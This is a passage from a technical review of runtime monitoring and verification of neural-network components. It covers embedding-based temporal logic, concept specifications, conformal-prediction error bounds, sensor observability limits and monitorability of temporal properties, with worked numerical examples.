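| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 | −0.018 |

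The specification fails at frame 15, in which the robot has grasped the object. The falling margin gave some warning of this, but its size is hard to interpret because distances between embeddings have no unit. An airport engineer can learn something about an aircraft from a margin of 0.3 metres, but a robot engineer can't work out how far the gripper is from the object from a margin of 0.006.

Kapoor and colleagues first tested the logic on 100 simulated drives of a small car, with an encoder trained for that task. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported events that are real with the share of real events that the monitor reports. A perfect monitor scores 1. Their monitor scored 0.85 for detecting when the car reached a goal and 0.80 for detecting when it entered a forbidden zone, and 31 per cent of its forbidden-zone alarms were false. In every test run, it correctly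 determined whether the car met a specification about the order of two goals.

They then compared it with two other methods on simulated robot arms. Both learn what successful runs look like in the embedding space and report departures from that pattern, much as the box monitor does with a network's own neurons.

| Method | Stacking blocks | Sorting blocks | Picking and placing | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
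| Embedding Temporal Logic | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 | 0.817 |
| Density model (logpZO) | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 | 0.790 |
| Clusters (PCA-kmeans) | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 | 0.751 |

The differences are modest, and none of the methods sorted well. The logic's main advantage is that it can express which condition failed and the order in which events occurred, which a general novelty score can't.

On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor reached a mean F1 score of 0.813, while Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that had to judge whether each phase was complete, reached 0.390. The monitor also recognised the correct order of the phases in four of five episodes. Because five episodes are very few and Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, the result is poor evidence about how the method would compare with a leading vision-language model now. On the longest task, which had four phases, even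 this small model scored slightly higher than the monitor, at 0.585 to 0.531.

### Concepts described in words

Reference images are a clumsy way to express some concepts. Vision-language models such as CLIP make it possible to use words, because they give texts and images embeddings in the same space. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, propose a specification language in which a developer can write

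the network predicts "truck" ⇒ wheels > ears

The symbol > means that the first concept is more strongly present in the image than the second. If the network labels an image a truck when ears are more prominent in it than wheels, something is probably wrong, even if the label is correct.

To measure a concept such as "wheels", the researchers write several captions that mention wheels and average their embeddings into one vector. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine similarity between this vector and the image's embedding, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If an image scores 0.27 for wheels and 0.21 for ears, "wheels > ears" is true. Because the language compares two concepts, it needs no threshold like the ε of Embedding Temporal Logic, but the concepts to compare must be chosen sensibly. An image "has" a concept if that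 concept is stronger than every other one on a list, so the result depends on which other concepts are listed.

The network under examination is usually not CLIP and has its own embedding space. Mangal and colleagues connect the two spaces with a map of the form

r(z) = Mz + d

where z is the embedding in the network under examination, and they choose M and d so that r(z) comes as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image across a training set. A verifier can then leave out CLIP's image encoder, which would make the proof far harder. They applied the method to a classifier for ten kinds of object, such as cars and trucks. The proof depends on the map, though. Where r(z) misses CLIP's embedding, the verifier is reasoning about a slightly different image from the one the camera took. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) extends this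 line of work to checks during operation.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, doubt that CLIP is precise enough. Terms with similar meanings can have similar embeddings, and CLIP may not separate "circle" from "octagon" well, the shapes that distinguish a speed limit sign from a stop sign. The paper also notes that a simple shape may be easier to find in an early layer than in the late layer that such methods use.

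They propose instead to attach a small linear classifier for each concept to a suitable layer of the network itself and train it on labelled pictures. With these classifiers, one can state properties such as

red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign

and search for a tiny change to an image that breaks them. The classifiers and the network return confidences between 0 and 1, so the search needs a version of logic that works with such numbers. One option is to multiply them. If the confidences are 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.2 for "stop sign", the degree to which the image breaks the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.58. The search looks for small changes to the pixels that increase this number.

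Searching for violations of a semantic property can expose faults that an attack on the label misses. For the property "not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign", a counterexample may be an image that the network still labels as a stop sign although the octagon classifier no longer detects an octagon. A test of the label alone would pass, because the label hasn't changed. But the counterexample doesn't show which part failed. The image may have fooled only the small octagon classifier, while the network used appropriate features to recognise the sign.

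Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that adding concept conditions to an ordinary attack never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a success. They expect this to make the search more efficient and the counterexamples more useful for retraining. Their short position paper includes no experiments, and the search may not become more efficient, because a smaller set of successful outputs can also be harder to reach.

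### When nearness and the concept differ

All the methods that use a separate encoder assume that images with the same meaning have nearby embeddings. Encoders achieve this only approximately, and which similarities they capture depends on what their training rewarded. If an engineer supplies three pictures of a closed gripper as targets, and all three show a green table, a new picture may be near the targets because of the table, or far from them because somebody has replaced it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant concepts. In the only real-robot episode where the monitor got the order wrong, the phases had overlapping embeddings. A later section covers the more basic problem of states that look alike to the camera.

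Experts also find it hard to dispute such a predicate, because they can object to a reference image but not to a distance of 0.409. Kapoor and colleagues list the lack of a full human-readable interpretation as a limitation of their logic. By the tests in the second section, "the gripper is holding the cup" is semantically meaningful, while "the embedding is within 0.409 of a target" is only a stand-in for it.

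Supporters reply that they can measure how good the stand-in is and set the threshold accordingly. Kapoor and colleagues take recordings in which the true condition is known for every frame, compute the distances, and choose the threshold with the best F1 score. Suppose the condition is true in three frames, with distances of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.42, and false in three others, with distances of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.35 finds two of the three true frames with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.80. A threshold of 0.42 finds all three with one false alarm, which raises the score to 0.86, so they would choose 0.42.

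No threshold classifies all six frames correctly, because a false frame lies closer to the target than a true one. Calibration can find the best compromise, but only a better encoder or better reference images can remove the overlap. The compromise should also reflect how serious each kind of error is. A second procedure, based on conformal prediction, favours finding every true frame. In the car experiment, it raised the share of goal frames that the monitor detected from 83 to 93 per cent, but lowered the share of the monitor's reports that were correct from 87 to 79 per cent.

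Calibration also adds back some of the work that this approach was meant to avoid. Adding a new concept takes only a few reference images, but setting its threshold takes recordings with reliable labels. A simulator can produce these labels automatically. For the real robot arms, the labels came from the gripper's sensor, which a monitor on the robot could have read directly. The approach is therefore most useful where people can label recordings afterwards but no instrument measures the condition during operation, as with a spilled drink or a badly folded shirt.

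## The case for statistical guarantees in place of proofs

Kapoor and colleagues used recordings with known outcomes to help choose thresholds for their monitor. Such recordings can also support a statistical guarantee. Engineers can measure how far a monitor's estimates were from the truth in past runs and use those errors to bound its error in the next run, without a formula for rain or a proof about the network.

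Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, argue that robots with learned parts are too complex for anyone to guarantee their safety from first principles. On this view, a bound on the probability of a wrong verdict is the strongest claim the evidence allows. A recorded run contains the effects of the real camera, the wet tarmac and the wind, even if nobody has modelled them, whereas a proof about TaxiNet's response to generated pictures leaves them out. The confidence intervals for TaxiNet also came from recorded data, but they relied on a simplified model of how the aircraft moves.

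### A bound from ranked errors

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into an error bound that is valid with a chosen probability. In its "split" form, engineers set aside some runs for calibration and never train on them. For each run, let the error be the predicted satisfaction margin minus the true one, so a positive error means that the monitor was too optimistic. Let d be the probability of a wrong bound that the engineers accept. They then take three steps:

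1. Compute the error on each of the n held-out runs and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
2. Compute p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − d)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Take the p-th smallest error as the bound C.

The error on a new run exceeds C with probability at most d. To see why, add the new error to the sorted list, which now has n + 1 entries. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions. It exceeds C only if it lands above position p, and there are n + 1 − p such positions. Therefore

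P(new error > C) = (n + 1 − p) / (n + 1) ≤ d

because p is at least (n + 1)(1 − d). Ties can only lower this probability, since an error equal to C does not exceed it.

With n = 199 and d = 0.05, p is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so C is the 190th smallest error. The new error exceeds C only if it ranks between 191st and 200th among all 200 errors, which has a probability of 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. With fewer than 19 runs, p would be larger than n and no finite bound would exist at this level.

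Suppose the taxiing aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line for the next ten seconds. A program predicts a margin of 2.4 metres, so the aircraft should stray at most 5.6 metres. If C is 1.7 metres, the lower bound on the true margin is 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7 metres, and the monitor reports that the requirement will hold, with the aircraft at most 7.3 metres off the line. If the predicted margin were 1.5 metres, the lower bound would be −0.2 metres and the monitor would report "inconclusive". To report that the aircraft will break the requirement, the monitor would need a second bound, on how far the prediction can fall below the true margin.

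The argument uses only the order of the errors, so it works for any predictor, however bad. A bad predictor has large errors, which make C large and most verdicts inconclusive. The method assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, although papers often describe it as free of assumptions about the distribution of the data. A later section covers what happens when conditions change after calibration.

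### Monitors that predict the rest of the run

A predictive monitor estimates the rest of a trace and gives a verdict on the completed trace, without waiting for a violation. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, to predict future states from those observed so far. They bound the prediction error in one of two ways.

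The direct method computes the margin of the whole predicted trace and subtracts C, as in the taxiing example. The indirect method puts a bound around the predicted state at every future step and computes the worst margin of any trace within these bounds. It shows which predicate may fail and when, which helps a planner choose another route. But all the bounds must hold at once, so the method divides the allowance d by the number of steps.

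The researchers tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or 2 seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and d = 0.05. The direct method's lower bound was correct in 96 of 100 test runs, close to the promised 95 per cent.

The indirect method had an allowance of 0.05 / 200, or 0.025 per cent, at each step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the formula gives p = 5,680, so the bound at each step was the largest error in any calibration run. As expected, the resulting margins were more conservative.

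Neither method certified a run that then broke the requirement. Lindemann and colleagues present this as agreement in 100 of 100 runs, but the count includes any runs that the monitor did not certify, so a monitor that always returned "inconclusive" would get the same score.

In a second test, two neural-network controllers steered a simulated car through a long left turn. With only 200 calibration runs per controller, the researchers used just the direct method. For a limit on the car's distance from the lane centre, the lower bound was correct in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. For one controller, the monitor certified a run that then broke the limit, which the guarantee permits. The researchers also checked a rule about how quickly the car must return towards the lane centre, which required a new C but no retraining of the predictor.

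A system can act on a statistical bound without waiting for a person. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case margin triggers a safety override of the learned controller.

### Errors of timing

A margin in metres does not show how much delay a system can tolerate. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) therefore replaces the single margin with a set of pairs, each combining a tolerable deviation in space with a tolerable shift in time.

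The five distances from the first section, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 metres, illustrate the idea. Suppose the aircraft must be within 1.5 metres of the line at 2 seconds:

| Possible shift in time | Distances that could occur at 2 seconds | Tolerable error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 m | 1.1 m |
| up to 1 second | 0.9, 0.4 or 1.1 m | 0.4 m |
| up to 2 seconds | 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.1 or 1.8 m | none, because 1.8 m breaks the rule |

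Computing the two tolerances separately gives 1.1 metres and 1 second. Together, deviations of this size could put the aircraft 2.2 metres from the line.

The set can also show which part of a specification is most fragile. Schön and Lindemann analysed a simulated F-16 flight that had to avoid a no-fly zone, clear a collision corridor by a deadline and climb in time. The climb left the least room for spatial error when timing errors were below 30 steps, but the corridor requirement became the tightest when they were larger. A single margin computed with perfect timing would have reflected only the climb.

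The analysis assumes a known trace and gives no probabilities, so it is more a tool for designers than a statistical guarantee. A predictive monitor could use it only with a separate bound on how early or late the monitor's predictions are.

### One monitor for many formulas

A direct monitor needs a new calibration each time operators change the specification. Hoxha and colleagues wanted to train and calibrate their monitor once and then check any formula from a family. Their formulas concern the recent past, for example "the way ahead has been clear for the last four steps", so the uncertainty comes from estimating distances and speeds from images, not from predicting the future.

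The monitor has two versions. The rolling monitor estimates only the current margin of each predicate, stores the estimates and combines them when a user asks about a formula. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the margin of each basic temporal condition in a fixed list, such as "always clear over the last 16 steps". It can then check any combination of these conditions formed with "and" and "or".

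No smaller set of quantities would be enough for such a family. Each basic condition is itself a formula in the family, so any representation that supports the whole family must let us recover all of those margins.

A single calibration can cover the family because "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger. If none of the basic margins is overestimated, the combined margin can't be overestimated either. Suppose the estimated margins of two conditions are 2.0 and 1.2, and C is 0.5 for both. Subtracting C gives lower bounds of 1.5 and 0.7, so the bound for "both conditions hold" is 0.7. To get a C that works for all conditions at once, the researchers rank the largest scaled error across the list instead of the error of one formula.

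The rolling and semantic-basis monitors differ in how errors accumulate. To certify "always clear over the last 16 steps", the rolling monitor must use a C that covers the largest error among 17 separate estimates. The semantic-basis monitor estimates the smallest margin in that window directly, which is harder to learn but leaves only one error to cover.

The benchmark is a simulated crossing in which a robot drives towards a goal while three pedestrians approach. The monitor receives overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels. There are seven predicates, so the rolling monitor estimates seven values per step, while the semantic-basis monitor estimates 70 (seven predicates, five window lengths, and "always" or "eventually"). The researchers used 1,000 calibration runs and allowed an error of 10 per cent. The table gives results for "always clear ahead", which was true at practically every step:

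| Window | C, semantic-basis | C, rolling | Steps certified, semantic-basis | Steps certified, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.33 | 0.21 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 4 steps | 0.39 | 0.38 | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| 16 steps | 0.56 | 2.25 | 87.4% | 60.0% |

The rolling monitor has the tighter bound for windows shorter than about three steps, but at 16 steps the semantic-basis monitor's bound is four times tighter. On Waymo driving recordings converted into simple overhead images, the semantic-basis monitor has the tighter bound at all three reported window lengths.

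Each value of C covers one formula. The researchers can change the formula without making new recordings, because they recompute C from stored errors, but the 10 per cent allowance then applies to each formula separately. A C that covers the whole family is at least as large as the C for any one formula in it.

The guarantee in the table also applies to one randomly chosen moment in a run. An operator is more likely to want bounds that hold at every moment. For the one-step window at the crossing, requiring such bounds raises C from 0.33 to 5.78 for the semantic-basis monitor and from 0.21 to 6.67 for the rolling one. The monitors then certify only about half of the steps, although the way ahead was clear. Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains the advantage under this stricter guarantee on both benchmarks, but their figures show this only for the Waymo data.

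### Surrogates for properties without a margin

All these methods need calibration runs where the true margin is known, but nobody has defined such a margin for properties such as privacy or explanation quality. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) outline a framework for monitoring such properties through surrogates, measurable quantities that stand in for the property. A common surrogate for correctness is how much an input differs from the training data.

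In this framework, engineers list the system's requirements, identify the inputs and outputs that could threaten each one, and attach a monitor to each of those inputs and outputs. They then test the monitors and keep logs after deployment. In the framework's example, a program diagnoses heart disease from electrocardiograms, ultrasound and patient records. If a monitor detects data unlike anything in training, a clinician makes the diagnosis instead.

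The framework covers far more kinds of requirement than conformal monitors do, but it has no error bound. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did not test the example system. They suggest that it may be enough to test a correctness monitor by checking whether it flags artificially altered data. A monitor that passes this test could still miss wrong diagnoses, like the activation monitors described earlier. They also hope to use recorded verdicts to estimate how often the system fails. The records would give the rate of alarms, but estimating the failure rate from it requires knowing how often the monitor is wrong.

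Conformal prediction could supply part of what is missing. Luo and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for any surrogate score, and a poor score only causes more false alarms. A hospital with enough confirmed misdiagnoses could therefore use them to calibrate a surrogate score.

### An average over all runs

The 5 per cent error rate that a conformal guarantee permits is an average over all situations, most of which are harmless. If violations occur in 1 per cent of runs, a monitor can miss all of them and still be well within that limit.

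Suppose a predictor always gives a margin of 2 metres. This is exactly right in 99 per cent of runs, but in the other 1 per cent the true margin is −1 metre, an error of 3 metres. About two of 199 calibration runs will have this large error, so the 190th smallest error is almost certainly 0. With C = 0, the monitor certifies every run. Its lower bound is correct 99 per cent of the time, better than the guaranteed 95 per cent, yet the monitor detects no violations.

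The Waymo results contain a milder case. One safety-critical condition, over a window of four steps, was true at 96 per cent of steps. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85 per cent of steps as safe, and 98.5 per cent of these certificates were correct, but it wrongly certified 31.9 per cent of the unsafe steps. The rolling monitor certified fewer steps overall and wrongly certified 10.4 per cent of the unsafe steps.

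The allowance also covers all runs, not just certified ones. The ranking argument establishes only that at most 5 per cent of all runs receive a wrong certificate. If the monitor certifies one run in ten, up to half of its certificates could be wrong. Lindemann and colleagues state in their theorem that a run satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − d if its predicted margin exceeds C, which could be misread to mean that at most 5 per cent of certificates are wrong.

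Lindemann and colleagues point out that the guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set gives a C that is too small. If C is the 190th smallest error from 199 runs and the errors are continuous, the true rate of wrong bounds is above 5 per cent for nearly half of all possible sets, usually by a percentage point or two. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which holds with high probability for the calibration data that the engineers have. To be 95 per cent confident of a true rate below 5 per cent, they would have to use the 195th smallest error instead of the 190th.

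The same paper covers analysts who keep adding data and decide when to stop. A team that collects runs until C looks small enough has chosen its calibration set based on the result, so the ordinary guarantee no longer applies.

### Bounds per class and per group

Luo and colleagues respond to the problem of rare violations by calibrating on unsafe situations alone. They require that

P(warning | the situation is unsafe) ≥ 1 − ε

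where ε is the largest acceptable share of missed violations. The ranking argument works as before, but within this class. Engineers collect n situations that turned out to be unsafe, sort the predicted margins and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest as a threshold. The system warns whenever a new predicted margin is at or below the threshold. The monitor doesn't need to know whether the current situation is unsafe, because it applies the same threshold to every situation.

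For the predictor that always gives 2 metres, the threshold would be 2 metres and the monitor would warn in every run. It would miss no violations, but it would be useless because the predictor can't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1 per cent in many set-ups with better predictors for driver alerts and robotic grasping.

Conformal prediction needs about 1/ε examples of unsafe situations to guarantee a miss rate of at most ε. With 30, engineers can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. An ordinary test on 30 unsafe situations could not establish this with high confidence, because a system that misses 5 per cent of them has a 21 per cent chance of catching all 30. Conformal prediction needs less data because it limits only the average miss rate over calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee.

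Even this small number of examples can be expensive when violations are rare. If 1 per cent of runs break the specification, the minimum requirements are:

| Largest share of violations missed | Unsafe runs needed | Total runs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 900 |
| 5% | 19 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 |

With the minimum amount of data, the threshold is the highest predicted margin of any unsafe run in the set. One badly misjudged run can then cause many false alarms, so a useful monitor normally needs more data. Violations on a real road may also be far rarer than 1 per cent, and nobody wants to cause them to calibrate a monitor. They are easier to produce in simulation, but the guarantee then holds only for the simulator.

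Engineers can also calculate a separate bound for each group of situations, such as dry and rainy runs. Otherwise, a 5 per cent overall allowance permits a wrong bound in every rainy run if only 5 per cent of runs are rainy. For a 5 per cent allowance, each group needs at least 19 calibration runs of its own. Four types of weather combined with day and night make eight groups, and limiting missed violations in each would require 19 unsafe runs per group, or 152 in total. The monitor must also identify the current run's group.

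Dividing the data further can't produce a guarantee for each individual situation, because a group that contains a single situation has no other runs to calibrate on. In medicine, there may be too little data even for the first division. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications*, object that medical data are often too scarce for large calibration sets. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, writing about fairness, knew of no method for detecting differences in accuracy between sub-populations during operation. They propose comparing how often a monitor flags patients of different ages, genders or races. This would be easier, but it would again measure alarms instead of errors.

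Separate bounds also don't prevent failures from occurring together. The guarantee limits the probability of a missed warning in each situation, but one missed warning may make the next more likely. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet, where many cars could miss a warning at the same time. They found that failures were not highly correlated in two sets of real driving data.

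## Can the truth of the property be determined at run time?

The error bounds in the previous section depend on calibration runs with known true margins. A monitor in operation has to give its verdict without the true margin, and it may fail for three reasons. There may be no known way to specify the property, the monitor's inputs may be the same whether or not the property holds, or every finite trace may be too short to decide it.

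### Writing the property down

Xie and colleagues remarked that anyone who could define a stop sign in terms of pixels would not need to train a network to detect one. The same is true of pedestrians, so the tasks that call for learned components are the ones that lack a specification.

The argument has a gap, because a formula can define something without offering a practical way to compute it. If R again turns a scene into an image, "x shows a pedestrian" could mean

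there is a scene s with a pedestrian in it such that R(s) = x

To evaluate this for a given picture, a program would have to search through all possible scenes, which is infeasible in a moving car. Offline verification is easier because it can start from scenes with pedestrians and work forwards to the images, as in the proof with generated runway pictures. Such a definition can therefore be useful before deployment even if no monitor could evaluate it. The definition still needs an accurate R, and it is also satisfied by a picture of a life-size poster if a real person could have produced the same picture.

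The difficulty mainly affects proofs about components that process images or text, and monitors that must recognise a concept in such data. It hardly affects the payment rule for agents, because the rule's predicates are exact. Statistical methods need correct labels for their calibration runs, but people can often provide these without being able to define the concept, as when they label pedestrians.

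One option is to define the property in terms of the world instead of the image, as the braking formula does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes this among its strategies for writing safety specifications. In a simulator this removes the difficulty, because the simulator stores every pedestrian's position. A real car has to estimate those positions with a detector, so even though the property is now defined, the car can't directly observe whether it holds.

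Another reply is to learn the missing definition. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from level 0, no specification, to level 7, an account of everything people might want. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula whose basic concepts come from neural networks. Specification networks and embedding predicates fit this description. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a proxy may track a concept well in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises for it. A learned predicate is therefore safer in a monitor that only reports than in one whose verdicts developers use for training, because training would reward the component for behaviour that the predicate wrongly accepts.

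Engineers can also restrict the property until a program can check it. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives an example in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Nobody can write a formula for "this DNA sequence is harmful to humans", but a synthesis machine can check whether a requested sequence is on a list that a biosafety board has approved. The machine then refuses every harmless sequence that the board hasn't approved and accepts any harmful one that it approved by mistake. Similarly, a car could brake for anything taller than 30 centimetres in its path, which would include most pedestrians but also many harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes.

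Engineers in industry face a more everyday version of the specification problem. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mostly for cars and telecommunications, for *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*. Five had trouble defining the metrics and limits that a monitor should check. Many models supply a confidence score, but it was unclear how the score relates to correct behaviour. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

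Four interviewees could observe only their model's inputs and outputs. One explained that the supplier didn't want to disclose the details, which would rule out any monitor that reads neuron values. The same engineer reported that computers in cars have little computing power to spare for monitoring, and that a second check rejects some correct detections. Another interviewee objected that responsibility for safety had moved from the model to the monitor, and said the two should provide it together.

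They got little help from standards. According to one interviewee, the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but none for software. Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the companies' contact persons helped choose the participants. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence scores to measured performance, for example by counting how many detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The monitor's threshold would then correspond to a measured rate of correct detections, although this wouldn't define what counts as a pedestrian.

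### When two situations give the same observation

Even a perfectly written property may be impossible to check with the available sensors. For example, the monitor may receive the same observation o in two states of the world, s and s′, where the property is true in s but false in s′.

1. The monitor computes its verdict from o alone, so it gives the same verdict in both states.
2. To be right in both, it would have to answer "true" in s and "false" in s′.
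3. No single verdict does this, so the monitor is wrong in at least one of the two states.

If a car's camera has completely fogged up, its picture is the same uniform grey whether the road is empty or a pedestrian is standing 8 metres ahead. No program that receives only this picture can correctly decide in both cases whether the property "no pedestrian within 10 metres" holds. A larger network or more training data would make no difference, because the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor computes its verdict. Guessing doesn't help either. If the monitor answers "true" with probability q and "false" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the empty road and q in front of the pedestrian, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. The monitor can avoid an error by answering "inconclusive", but that leaves the truth undetermined.

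Conversely, if states with different truth values never give the same observation, each observation determines the right verdict. A correct monitor therefore exists in principle, though it may be difficult to find.

In the fog, then, no monitor that uses only the camera can be semantically correct for this property, whether it relies on written rules or learned representations. A pretrained encoder can't restore the missing information, because identical pictures have identical embeddings. It can even lose more information by giving different pictures nearly the same embedding. Agents' logs can also lack the information a monitor needs, since a user who read the payment form and one who clicked "OK" without reading it leave the same entry.

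A statistical guarantee can remain valid in fog, but the monitor will give more false alarms. Suppose the monitor may miss at most 5 per cent of the situations with a pedestrian nearby, and fog turns the picture grey in 10 per cent of them. The monitor then has to warn on grey pictures, even when the fog hides an empty road.

### What memory and a second sensor add

A monitor that stores earlier pictures has more information, but the proof still applies with two histories in place of the two states. If the histories s₀, …, sₜ and s′₀, …, s′ₜ produce the same sequence of observations, and the property is true after one and false after the other, even a monitor that stores every observation is wrong in one case.

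Memory is useful when combined with assumptions about motion. Suppose the last clear picture showed the nearest pedestrian 34 metres ahead. The car is driving at 5 metres per second, and we assume nobody runs towards it faster than 3 metres per second. The distance then shrinks by at most 8 metres per second.

| Time since the last clear picture | Smallest possible distance | Verdict on "no pedestrian within 10 metres" |
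|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 34 m | true |
| 1 s | 26 m | true |
| 2 s | 18 m | true |
| 3 s | 10 m | inconclusive |
| 4 s | 2 m | inconclusive |

These verdicts follow from the last clear picture and the assumption, which excludes every history in which a pedestrian arrives sooner, and not from the grey pictures. The car can also gain time by braking. If it starts to brake when the fog closes in and stops after 1 second and 2.5 metres, the verdict stays "true" for about seven seconds.

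The observations don't show whether the assumption is correct. If a parked van hid a child when the camera took its last clear picture, the monitor would still report "true" for the next two seconds.

A second sensor can separate states that the first can't. If the car also has radar, two states are indistinguishable only when both the picture and the radar reading are the same. Radar works in fog, so it can often distinguish the empty road from the road with a pedestrian.

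States that can already be told apart remain so when a sensor is added, but a faulty sensor may fail to separate states that look the same without it. An empty road with a working radar and a road with a pedestrian and a broken radar can both give a grey camera picture and no radar echo. Engineers have to assume that the radar works, or test it separately, before they can conclude anything from the missing echo.

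Engineers can check whether a given set of sensors determines the property by looking for two recordings with the same readings but different truth values. Such a pair proves that the sensors don't determine the property. A search that finds no such pair is weaker evidence, because the next drive may produce one.

### Safety monitors trained without run-time ground truth

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) deals with the missing ground truth by changing the property. Its monitor estimates from the picture whether the network usually reads road signs correctly in such conditions, instead of determining whether it has read a particular sign correctly. Two identical pictures then have the same correct verdict, so the pair of states in the fogged-camera case no longer causes a contradiction.

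The network in their experiment distinguishes seven speed limits and reads 98 per cent of clear test pictures correctly. The researchers built the monitor as follows:

1. They chose two factors that could harm the network's performance. These were haze, from fog or spray, and blur, from rain or grease on the lens.
2. They applied each factor at five strengths, including zero, to 4,110 pictures of signs. The 25 combinations gave 102,750 pictures.
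3. They measured the network's accuracy for each combination.
4. They gave all the pictures in a combination the same label, "normal driving" for an accuracy above 70 per cent, "reduced speed" for 40 to 70 per cent, and "stop or hand over to a person" below 40 per cent.
5. They trained a second network to predict this label from the picture alone.

The method works without ground truth during operation because the researchers had it during development. They knew the number on each original sign, and adding haze to a picture doesn't change the number.

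Fifteen combinations fell into the first class, seven into the second and three into the third. The monitor classified 92 per cent of the test pictures correctly. A monitor that always output "normal driving" would have classified 60 per cent correctly.

This is a promising result for a small demonstration, but the label describes a group of pictures rather than a single one. Even a monitor that always assigned the correct class could allow normal driving in conditions where the network misreads almost 30 per cent of signs. The thresholds of 70 and 40 per cent were only examples, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own in a safety case.

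The test also used the same 25 combinations as the training. The researchers shuffled the pictures before dividing them, so different versions of the same photograph almost certainly ended up in both sets. The 92 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well the monitor would perform in real fog, which is rarely uniform across a picture, or with an unlisted problem, such as a sticker on the sign. Vardal and colleagues say the method needs validation on more realistic examples. A suitable test would be to drive past signs with known speed limits in real fog and compare the network's accuracy with the monitor's verdicts.

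### Properties that no finite trace settles

Even with exact predicates and perfect sensors, a monitor has only a finite trace, which may not settle whether a property holds. *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers* (Pnueli and Zaks, 2006) defines a property as monitorable after a given trace if some finite continuation would settle it as true or false. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) calls a property monitorable if this holds after every possible trace. If it doesn't, the system can reach a point after which the monitor will never give a verdict.

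Three properties of a delivery robot show the difference:

| Property | Settled as true by | Settled as false by | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collide | nothing | a collision | yes |
| Eventually stop | a stop | nothing | yes |
| Always eventually report | nothing | nothing | no |

"Always eventually report" means that, at every moment, the robot will report again at some later time. A year of silence doesn't violate this property, because the robot may still report tomorrow. Nor is it enough that the robot has reported every minute so far, since it may fall silent forever. No finite trace can prove or refute the property, so the monitor returns "inconclusive" for as long as it runs.

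A monitorable property doesn't guarantee a useful monitor. "Never collide and always eventually report" is monitorable because a collision at any point would violate it, but its monitor can never detect that the reports have stopped.

The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "At every moment, a report follows within 60 seconds" is violated once 60 seconds pass without a report. This requirement is stricter, and somebody has to choose the number, but it is probably closer to what the robot's owner wanted. If runs have a definite end, as an agent's session does, a monitor can also check at the end whether the required event occurred.

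This limit applies only to methods that check a trace. An offline proof can establish "always eventually report" for a model of the robot, for instance by showing that its main program always returns to the reporting instruction after a limited number of steps. Predictive monitors avoid the problem because they evaluate the property over a fixed period. Most of the specifications in earlier sections either have deadlines or forbid an event, so in practice this limit matters less than the difficulty of defining and observing the properties.

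### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

A proof about the whole system covers every state in its model, including states that the sensors can't tell apart. If such a proof applied to the real world, nobody would have to determine whether the property holds during operation. Researchers disagree about how far such proofs can apply to the real world.

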